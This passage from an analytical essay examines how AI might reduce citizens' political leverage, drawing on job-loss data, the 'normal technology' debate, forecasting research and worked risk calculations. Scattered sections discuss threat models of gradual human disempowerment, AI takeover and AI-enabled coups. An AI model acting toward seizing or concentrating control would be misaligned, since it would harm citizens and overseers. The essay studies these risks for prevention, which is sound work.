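The loss of American factory jobs to China gives some idea of how long such a reaction takes. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), the United States had 3 million (18%) fewer manufacturing jobs in 2006 than in 2000. The 2001 recession, offshoring and growing trade with China all contributed. The national figures still looked healthy, since unemployment averaged only 4.6% in 2006 and the country had millions more jobs than before the recession. But many people who lost factory work found only worse jobs, and some towns never recovered. Their resentment, along with cultural conflicts, helped create a large group of voters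 in the Midwest who had little to gain from the established order. These voters had their greatest effect on a presidential election in 2016, at least ten years after most of the jobs had gone.

If office workers began losing ground in 2023 and the delay were the same as for factory workers, the political effects would peak in the mid-2030s or later. But one case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the delay could be shorter for office workers because there are more of them and politicians tend to hear from them more often. Displaced office workers may also find it harder to recover by moving to more complex jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites early evidence that AI affects both routine and non-routine office work, whereas earlier automation mostly threatened routine tasks.

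### Why the effects might take decades

The main case for a slow process comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who also examined the election deepfakes of 2024. They call their view "AI as normal technology". By "normal" they mean that AI, which they compare to electricity, will change society the way other general-purpose technologies have, through a long chain of steps between invention and effect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on their essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

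Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Developers build a model, they turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous.

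A government would go on needing human tax officials for years after AI could do their work. Before the tax office can dismiss its staff, it has to buy and test a system, connect it to old records, and decide who is liable for mistakes. Legislators may also have to change the law on appeals.

Critics reply that AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology, and often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a product to millions of people overnight, but diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, depends on what people do with it and for how long. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most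 doctors said they used AI, but many of those uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and chatbot use has grown quickly since. But even current user numbers would be poor evidence about political bargaining power, because a clerk who asks a chatbot to improve an email is still doing the job and paying tax on the salary.

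A better objection is that diffusion could speed up. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. Factories had to rearrange their machines and train their workers before electricity made them more productive. An AI agent that could do a whole job might need much less reorganisation, because a manager could assign it work as they would a new employee. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

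### The missing office jobs

Employment figures are better evidence than user numbers, because they show whether employers need people. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 growth trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had made these cuts mostly by not hiring, rather than by laying people off.

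The study offers AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall shrinks from 1.5 million jobs to roughly 350,000. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, gives a figure twice the 1.5 million estimate, but for a different group of office sectors.

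Timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in office jobs. Employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, and employers can't have replaced many people with it straight away, so something else must have started the decline. However, Levanon points out that these sectors had only just returned to their old trend by late 2022. If they had not overshot it, the end of a hiring boom explains less of the decline than it seems to. Their output also kept growing while their workforce shrank, as it would if AI were doing more of the work, although other ways of saving labour would have the same effect.

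AI could reduce workers' bargaining power without reducing their numbers. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much their workers actually use AI. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used it most, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, while top earners had no measurable loss. That pattern would fit Bell and Korinek's loop. But the losses were largest in service work, which is a little surprising, so other changes in the job market may explain part of them.

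The evidence fits both a slow process that has begun in the labour market and a slump in office work that has little to do with AI. Data on the hiring of young people may be the earliest way to tell which explanation is right. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If that gap keeps widening after interest rates fall, AI becomes a more likely explanation.

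### Whether it could take years instead of decades

Some people who expect humans to lose control gradually don't expect it to take long. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He put the chance of this happening between 2030 and 2040 at 40%. Kulveit and colleagues give no dates of their own. In their title, "gradual" means that the process needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities, so it could in principle be over within ten years.

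Forecasts about jobs also point to earlier dates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years*, describes three levels of disruption Anthropic has outlined for the American job market. These scenarios come from a company that sells AI, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely on which jobs are vulnerable. Still, agents that can finish a week's work make the earlier dates more plausible than they were when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay.

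Even in the headline scenario, four in five white-collar workers would still have their jobs in 2030, and would still pay tax and vote. For a government to stop needing its citizens, AI would also have to replace most manual workers, police and soldiers, which would require robots as well as software and seems unlikely before 2036. A sudden loss of office jobs is a more realistic danger before then, and it would bring forward the anger and inequality that Bell and Korinek describe. It might also provoke resistance, which a slower decline would not.

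### Whether political rights depend on being needed

Pensioners in democracies can vote, and politicians court them, even though their governments no longer need their work. This suggests that political rights rest on laws, habits and moral beliefs as well as on economic need. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, makes a similar reply to the theory of gradual disempowerment. It argues that even if AI controls much of the economy, people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

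Norway seems to support this view, since it shows that oil money does not have to destroy democracy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it as a resource-rich democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens.

But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so its voters could decide what to do with the money. It also still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. The case shows that a democracy can survive when its government loses one form of dependence on citizens, if its institutions are already strong. It is weak evidence about a country whose government no longer depends on its citizens for anything. The example of pensioners is weak for a similar reason. Most voters are workers who expect to grow old, and they would resist if a government took the vote from the retired. If hardly anyone worked, no group with economic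 power would have the same reason to defend the rest.

The objection weakens the claim that people would automatically lose their rights once they lost their economic value. Laws and beliefs can outlast the conditions that produced them, perhaps for generations. The risk is that a government that wanted to remove a right would lose much less by doing so, and over several decades, at least one government probably would want to.

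### Whether AI could strengthen citizens

AI might also give citizens more influence. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, argues that it spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, which could help citizens deal with politicians. For example, an AI agent could compare a minister's claim with the evidence and with what the minister said last year. In a study of around 3,000 people, those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true from false information, but their gains were about the same as from an ordinary internet search.

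In 2016 a group of activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, examines the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes suspicious ones. Citizens already had the right to ask how politicians spend public money, but few had the time to read thousands of receipts.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that Athenian democracy worked, to the extent that it did, because citizens had time to govern, while modern voters elect someone to do it for them. If AI took over productive work, people could spend far more of their lives governing themselves. The comparison with Athens is not entirely encouraging, since slaves did much of the work there and had no vote.

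Page's optimism depends on AI agents serving the people who use them, and on competition and transparency preventing AI companies from slanting what the agents tell people. Page also describes the opposite outcome, in which a government assigns an AI agent to watch each citizen.

Even if the conditions hold, better information mainly improves deliberate influence. It helps people vote well, complain effectively and catch corrupt politicians, but it doesn't replace the bargaining power of people whose work the government needs. Officials lose office over false receipts because voters, courts or colleagues can still penalize them. These uses of AI could therefore be most valuable in the next few years, while institutions still respond, especially if citizens use them to obtain lasting protections.

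### Slow does not mean late

Even if citizens lose influence over decades, the process can begin early. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that AI can weaken institutions without fully automating human work, and that some of these changes are already under way. Officials who read public comments, for instance, used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cared about the subject. Once AI can write such a letter for anyone, officials may misjudge what the public wants even if every letter comes from a real person.

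The loss of influence could also become irreversible before it hurts citizens. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People would therefore be getting richer during the years when they could most easily protect themselves. *Position* concludes that legislators must pass a tax on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

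Even if citizens keep their liberties for decades, the deadline for protecting them could be only a few years away. As an invented example, suppose a government relies on its citizens for 90% of the money and work it needs in 2027, and that this share falls by three percentage points a year. Suppose also that citizens can force through a constitutional reform while the share is above 50%, and that the government starts to remove their liberties when it reaches 20%. The liberties would last until about 2050, but citizens would lose the power to protect them in about 2040. If it takes eight years to campaign for the reform and bring it into force, they would have to start by 2032.

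Governments' dependence on their citizens wouldn't fall steadily, and nobody knows where the thresholds are. But governments and researchers could measure the decline long before it reached a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of national income that go to workers and to AI, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation becomes. In the United States, workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. A country could also track the share of its tax revenue that comes from people's work, and the number of public services it could still run without AI.

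## How far ahead political effects can be forecast, and how to weigh the forecasts

Predicting when AI will cause a political harm requires forecasting both what AI will be able to do by a given year and what governments, companies and citizens will do with it. Some people have forecast AI's capabilities well in recent years, but forecasts of its political effects have a worse record. Anyone choosing between predicted dates therefore needs to know which kind of forecast each date depends on more, and how much change it assumes in today's AI and institutions.

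### The technological horizon

Lazar's technological horizon limits the amount of change rather than the number of years. The AI has to be a plausible extension of systems that researchers can already study, and the society using it has to have much the same laws, markets and political divisions as today's.

If society changes as well, a forecaster has to imagine a new society and then guess how AI would affect it. If the AI is purely hypothetical, almost anything could follow. Researchers also cannot make such a system safer, short of stopping AI research altogether, because it does not exist yet.

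Lazar's main example is AI agents. They might remain too unreliable for important work for years, become as good as a competent person with a computer, or become better than people at everything. Lazar asks how each outcome would affect a society like the present one, without predicting which will happen. All three are close enough to existing agents for the question to have useful answers.

He looks for conditional claims about specific features. For example, agents act on people's behalf and would do so on platforms that a few large companies already control, so they will tend to give those companies more power. That claim can be true even if competition or antitrust law prevents the companies from gaining any. Regulators can also use it to decide where to intervene. An overall prediction, such as "agents will end democracy by 2035", requires knowledge of everything else that will affect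 democracy before then.

But conditional claims have no dates. It is fairly safe to say that a coup becomes easier if the army consists of machines that obey one person, but this doesn't help anyone judge whether to expect such an army in 2030 or 2050. To get a date, a forecaster has to estimate when the condition will hold, which brings back much of the uncertainty that Lazar's method avoids.

### Whether transformative AI lies within the horizon

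Lazar defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every part of society, with new abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. To decide whether people can say anything useful about it yet, he asks whether it will develop from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives.

He answers yes to both, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. Writing in 2025, he saw a real chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. If it did, it would probably come from the companies that already lead the field, and its design would be similar to that of their current models. He also considered the world's main social structures fairly stable, despite that year's political turmoil.

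His first answer has held up so far, since the agents of 2026 are still built on large language models. The second is more doubtful, because institutions can evidently change a lot in ten years even when AI plays little part. By one common measure, the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from almost half in 2016 to just over a quarter in the mid-2020s.

Political effects are therefore, surprisingly, easier to analyse if AI advances quickly. If transformative AI arrived in 2029, courts, parties and companies would be roughly the same as today's, but nobody can say much about what institutions will be like in 2050.

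The argument about gradual disempowerment also falls partly within the horizon and partly beyond it. A tax office that replaces half its clerks with AI is within the horizon, because both the office and the software are familiar. A state that needs nothing from its citizens is beyond it, because by then, the theory predicts, the institutions Lazar holds fixed will have changed. Lazar thinks it is more justified to describe how society might reach an end state than to picture the end state alone. This favours theories that specify each step, such as which source of tax revenue shrinks first, because people can check the early steps.

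### Objections to looking ahead

One objection is that forecasters fall into technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. Early writers on social media expected personalised feeds to trap everyone among people who agreed with them, because the technology made this possible, but the reality was more complicated. Forecasters who were wrong about AI in elections made a similar mistake.

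Harms that few people predicted can also appear. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health. People had thought far more about fake videos than about how chatbots might affect lonely users.

Lazar replies that saying a technology makes an outcome more likely still allows that people can prevent it, and that the purpose of such claims is to show them how. This is a good defence of his own method, but it doesn't defend forecasters who leave out the conditions their forecasts depend on.

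Fisher and Severini (2025) suggest a deeper reason why the disputes continue. They studied the debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would transform society. They conclude that the two sides disagree mainly about how technology has changed history and will change it in future, rather than about AI itself. If that is right, two people could agree about every test result and still expect the political effects decades apart, so better tests would not bring their forecasts closer together.

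The other main objection is that people are bad at predicting social change. Lazar largely agrees, and adds that futurists seldom check their old predictions. But he argues that some harms will arrive before anyone can develop a remedy, so somebody has to think about them in advance.

Lazar also points out that a successful warning can look like a mistake afterwards. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems could discriminate against minorities, and proposed ways to reduce the bias. The harm so far has been smaller than readers of their work might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit.

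Warnings can prompt people to prevent the outcome they forecast. This makes past warnings harder to judge, but it doesn't excuse every failed forecast. Anyone who defends a forecast this way should be able to say who acted on the warning and what they did differently. The defence fails for deepfake election adverts, because campaigns broadcast them with little hindrance.

### When human-level AI might arrive

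Several prominent forecasts now place human-level AI late in the near term or shortly after it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, or roughly between late 2028 and late 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that earlier in 2026 he had estimated three to five years, although news outlets differ on his previous figures. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

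Legg and Hassabis may be forecasting different things. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a very hard test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Legg's word "minimal" suggests a lower standard. An AI could meet that standard in 2027 and still fail Hassabis's test for years, and meeting either standard would not show whether it could run a government ministry.

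Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures AI progress with an index that combines many tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Other models improved by only 6 points a year.

Judging by these figures, extending a trend works reasonably well until somebody invents a better method, but it can't predict when that will happen. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. Growth of 6 points a year from then on would have put the best score at about 148 in November 2026, but GPT-5 had already reached 150 in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. Extending the faster trend from September 2024 gives about 167 for the same month, only half a year behind the actual result.

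Experts' opinions have been much less steady than the index. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then fell out of favour in the second half of 2025. Early in 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was imminent. Throughout these changes, AI became slightly more useful every month. Each change in opinion was probably in part a shared reaction to the news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) adds that the debate continues because no clear evidence has settled it.

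### One forecaster's record on capability and politics

Kokotajlo, who wrote about the last date for preventing an AI takeover, offers an unusually direct comparison between the two kinds of forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He went through the results with Collier in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

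The story was largely right about capabilities. Kokotajlo predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before they answered. He also predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026, and if anything he underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots. His main technical error was expecting companies to build chip factories faster than they did.

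He was mostly wrong about politics. He expected a lot of AI propaganda and censorship from 2024, and thought that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate sets of online services. He says that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left when deciding which posts to remove, and he assumed this would continue. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, some companies became more neutral, and others supported Donald Trump. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the progress of AI.

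Kokotajlo also thinks bot propaganda might be as influential as he feared without anyone noticing, because the people who run the bots don't publish their results. A forecast of covert influence may therefore be impossible to score even after its date has passed.

This is only one forecaster, and Collier probably wouldn't have interviewed him about a story that had turned out badly. Bold public claims about AI seem to do worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site is small and unsigned, and it deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate means little. But three of the four failed predictions were about AI taking over people's work by making radiologists obsolete,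 writing 90% of code, and joining the workforce as agents in 2025. Like Kokotajlo's political errors, these failures came from forecasting what people would do with AI, not just what it could do.

### What research on political forecasting has found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied political forecasts since the 1980s. In his best-known project, he followed 284 experts for about 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. His main finding was that the experts were overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

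Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did much better than a comparison group of undergraduates, though those working in their own specialism did no better than experts from other fields. The experts also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes change will be as common as it has been in the past. But people are wrong to summarise this research, as they often do, as showing that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

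The better forecasters, whom Tetlock calls foxes, drew on many ideas and were wary of grand theories. Hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, did worse. This is a reason to be cautious about the main arguments on AI and political freedom. "Rulers will stop listening to people they no longer need" is one big idea, and so is "new technology always spreads slowly." Either could be right, but a forecaster who relies on only one is likely to be too confident about dates.

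Tetlock also says that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If that is true of AI, alarm about the next election will tend to be exaggerated, and people will give too little attention to changes that take 20 years. The record on elections fits the first half of this pattern, but it is too early to test the second.

Most of these predictions covered at most five years. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) used a smaller set of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The experts predicted which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change. Both change slowly and have known warning signs, so forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting them.

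The forecasters did surprisingly well. One measure of accuracy is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a country where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guesswork scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Tetlock and colleagues found that in forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and others scored 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast. Even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86, and specialists had no advantage.

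However, the scores measure whether forecasters knew which countries were at risk, which is easier than knowing when something would happen. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. They also describe the samples as small and the measures of expertise as inadequate.

For AI and political freedom, the results suggest that experts might be able to say many years ahead where repression is most likely, even if they can't say when. Political scientists already know many warning signs, such as loyalist courts and harassment of the press. It is less clear that the results apply to gradual disempowerment. That process is slow, like the spread of nuclear weapons, but no country has been through it, so nobody knows which warning signs are reliable.

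### What expert panels expect

Few surveys have asked experts about AI and democracy in particular. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that brings out experts' disagreements instead of pushing them towards a consensus. The researchers invited 203 people who worked on AI policy in Europe, and 29 took part, 22 of them in the first round, in April and May 2024.

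In that round, participants chose up to three risks they considered most prominent for democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 (55%) chose the concentration of power in AI companies. Ten (46%) chose disinformation, together with filter bubbles and targeted election messages. Nine chose discrimination, seven chose job losses and inequality, and only five chose privacy and surveillance.

Power concentration came first by only two people, so another panel could easily have reversed the top two. Participants were mostly academics, officials and staff of think tanks and campaign groups, with only two from industry. The figure for surveillance may be low because of where they live, since the worst documented abuses have happened outside the European Union.

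More importantly, the question was about which risks mattered, not when they would arrive. The option on power concentration mentioned only AI companies, and no option covered a president or general seizing power. The 55% is therefore evidence that European specialists worry about big technology firms, but it is not evidence of whether they expect an AI-enabled coup by 2036.

Other questions in the survey did include dates. About 81% of participants thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only 28% expected strong global rules on AI by the end of the decade, although 86% wanted them. These answers suggest that people who know European policy well expect protective measures to arrive late.

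Forecasting tournaments can reward accuracy and ask for probabilities by particular dates. For *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons, and they had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much. The tournament was about threats to humanity's existence rather than political freedom, but it suggests that more debate won't produce an agreed date and that people shouldn't wait for one.

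### Turning a long-range risk into yearly risks

Davidson's estimate of roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in 30 years doesn't show how the risk is spread over that period. The simplest assumption is that it is the same every year. The yearly risk is then the figure that adds up to 10% after 30 years:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/30) ≈ 0.35%

The risk over any shorter period follows from the yearly risk:

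risk over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

This gives 0.7% for the two-year near term and about 3.5% for ten years. Tetlock and colleagues use the same formula and warn that people often get such calculations wrong. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, for example, the risk over a century is 63%. Some people add up the years and get 100%, while others give 1%, the same as for a single year.

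A constant risk is a poor model for a danger that depends on AI which doesn't exist yet. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the necessary AI exists by the end of 2029, and that once it exists the risk is 2% a year. There is no risk in the first three years, and seven years of possible risk from 2030 to 2036:

risk by the end of 2036 = 0.5 × (1 − 0.98⁷) ≈ 6.6%

This figure leaves out the chance that the AI arrives after 2029, so it is slightly too low. The table compares these two patterns with a third invented one, in which all of the 10% lies between 2030 and 2036 because governments have adapted by then.

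| Pattern of risk | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 0.7% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 50% chance of the necessary AI by the end of 2029, then 2% a year | 0% | 6.6% | 21% |
| All between 2030 and 2036 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The patterns with no near-term risk have the most risk over ten years, so the lack of near-term risk is a poor reason to think a danger is small or even far away. Two people can also agree that the risk is 10% over 30 years while their estimates for the period up to 2036 differ by a factor of three.

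Three years without a coup would barely help us determine which pattern is right, because the chance of no coup by the end of 2029 is 99% if the risk is constant and 100% under the other two patterns. Whether the necessary AI had arrived by then would be much more informative. Under the second pattern, the risk for 2030 to 2036 would rise to 13% if it had arrived, and if it hadn't, there would be no risk until it did.

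The political half of the calculation is the less certain one, because nobody has any record from which to estimate the 2% a year. If the AI arrives by the end of 2029, the risk by the end of 2036 is 6.6% at that rate, but it would be 0.7% at 0.2% a year and 26% at 10% a year. Moving the arrival date to the end of 2032 changes the risk less, from 6.6% to 3.9%. Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would help only a little while the yearly rate is so uncertain.

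It would also be a mistake to put Legg's 65% straight into the calculation, because institutions would still have to come to depend on AI, and "Minimal AGI" could exist for years before they did. Using the 65% unadjusted would give about 11% by the end of 2036, with the risk starting in 2028.

### How to weigh a forecast

A forecaster's good record should count mainly on the kind of question where they earned it. Kokotajlo's success with AI assistants is a reason to take his dates for AI capabilities seriously, but his political forecasts from the same story failed. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI-enabled coups, so the best substitute is a record on related questions, such as how quickly armies adopt new weapons or how often elected leaders take over the courts.

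Agreement between forecasters is worth less if they share information, employers or assumptions. Statisticians can estimate how much less with a simple formula, where n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.8 independent forecasters. With a hundred such forecasters, the figure is still just under 2. Legg and Hassabis work for the same company. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says AGI is close and set up an institute in September to debate what should follow it. Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts should therefore count as little more than one. The same applies to coup estimates from people connected with Forethought. A political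 scientist who studies armies and has never worked with either group could add more than another AI researcher.

Forecasts with stated conditions are more useful than a single figure for "the risk to democracy from AI", because readers who reject a condition can still use the rest. For example, a reader who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this century can adjust nonplus's 23% accordingly. Asking for the same forecast over two, ten and thirty years is also useful. If the three answers are almost identical, the forecaster probably has a general feeling of danger rather than a view about dates.

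Most forecasters have something to gain from their answer. Investors are more likely to support an AI company if they expect its products to match human workers soon. Researchers who study a danger get more attention and funding if it seems close, and Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to raise false alarms for this kind of reason. Sceptics known for doubting AI also have reasons not to change their minds. But people with a stake often know the most. Hassabis, for example, can see models that the public can't. A forecaster's stake is a reason to check for errors in the direction that benefits them, and to give more weight to people who say something against their own interests.

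Finally, forecasters should state what would prove them wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 was specific enough. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was close but slightly too high. "AI will undermine democracy" can't be scored because it has no date or measure.

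Open Philanthropy notes that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check if nobody is still collecting reliable data when the forecast date arrives. This is a particular problem for forecasts about political freedom, because a government that jails its critics may also stop publishing prison statistics and expel the researchers who count arrests. Forecasts of repression should therefore use measures that people outside the country can collect, such as satellite images of prisons or interviews with exiles.

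A probability such as 10% over 30 years is also hard to test, because neither a coup nor its absence would prove it wrong. Forecasters can partly solve this by adding predictions that fall due earlier. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree on such questions and stake their reputations on the answers. For instance, people who expect an AI-enabled coup by 2036 and people who don't could both say now how likely the Emirates are to meet their target for AI agents in government. The result would show whose forecasts of adoption to trust more, though not whether a coup is coming.

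## Whether concern about the future takes attention from present harms

If people could work on every threat to political freedom at once, disagreement about dates would matter less. Critics of warnings about future AI argue that they can't, and that the warnings come at the expense of people whom AI already harms. This distraction argument has three steps:

1. Attention is limited.
2. Warnings about future AI draw attention away from the harms AI does now.
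3. Present harms therefore go unaddressed.

"Attention" can mean public worry, news coverage, money, researchers' time or space on a legislature's agenda, and the argument may hold for some of these but not others. The argument also depends on the attention otherwise going to present harms, but a newspaper that drops an article about AI and human extinction may replace it with one about football.

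### The argument and its mirror image

The argument that concern about AI's future takes attention from its present harms became prominent in 2023, when leading scientists and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. An editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that such talk encourages countries to race to build AI and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

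Concern about the future could take attention from present harms even if everyone involved is sincere. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a complaint from researchers on present harms that people worried about advanced AI are better organised, recruit more students and place more sympathisers in influential jobs. Officials who take most of their advice from one group will tend to work on that group's problems, such as tests for runaway AI, and have less time for others, such as rules on police cameras.

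Some critics object less to considering future risks than to who decides which risks get attention. Jackson and Woolley predict longer-term risks to democracy but want policymakers to rely less on industry professionals. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective regulation.

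The opposite charge is that people who concentrate on today's harms leave society unprepared for larger ones. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, criticises the wish to push the question of existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out) into the distant future. For political freedom, this charge is strongest where action is only useful before the first harm occurs. If legislators spent 2027 and 2028 entirely on campaign deepfakes, they might miss their chance to decide who can command an automated army.

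Both charges depend on attention being scarce. Someone who believes that warnings about coups don't distract from work on surveillance has little reason to fear that such work distracts from preparing for coups. The two kinds of work may even help each other, since present harms can make later catastrophes worse, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues.

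In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar replies that whether advocacy for one issue hurts or helps another is "an empirical matter". He also calls the complaint about distraction "wrong on every level", which is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because the evidence might show that distraction does happen in some places.

### An experiment on public concern

The best evidence on public worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

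One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, present risks and benefits. In February they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. In May they rated how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The June experiment repeated all three questions.

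The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Their effect on ratings of present risks was less consistent:

| Rating of present risks | First experiment to ask | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

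Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would have passed the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the February rise in capability was clearly more than chance. The fall in perceived impact, the one result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any fall in June was unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points.

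Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Present harms remained their main concern even after they read about threats to humanity.

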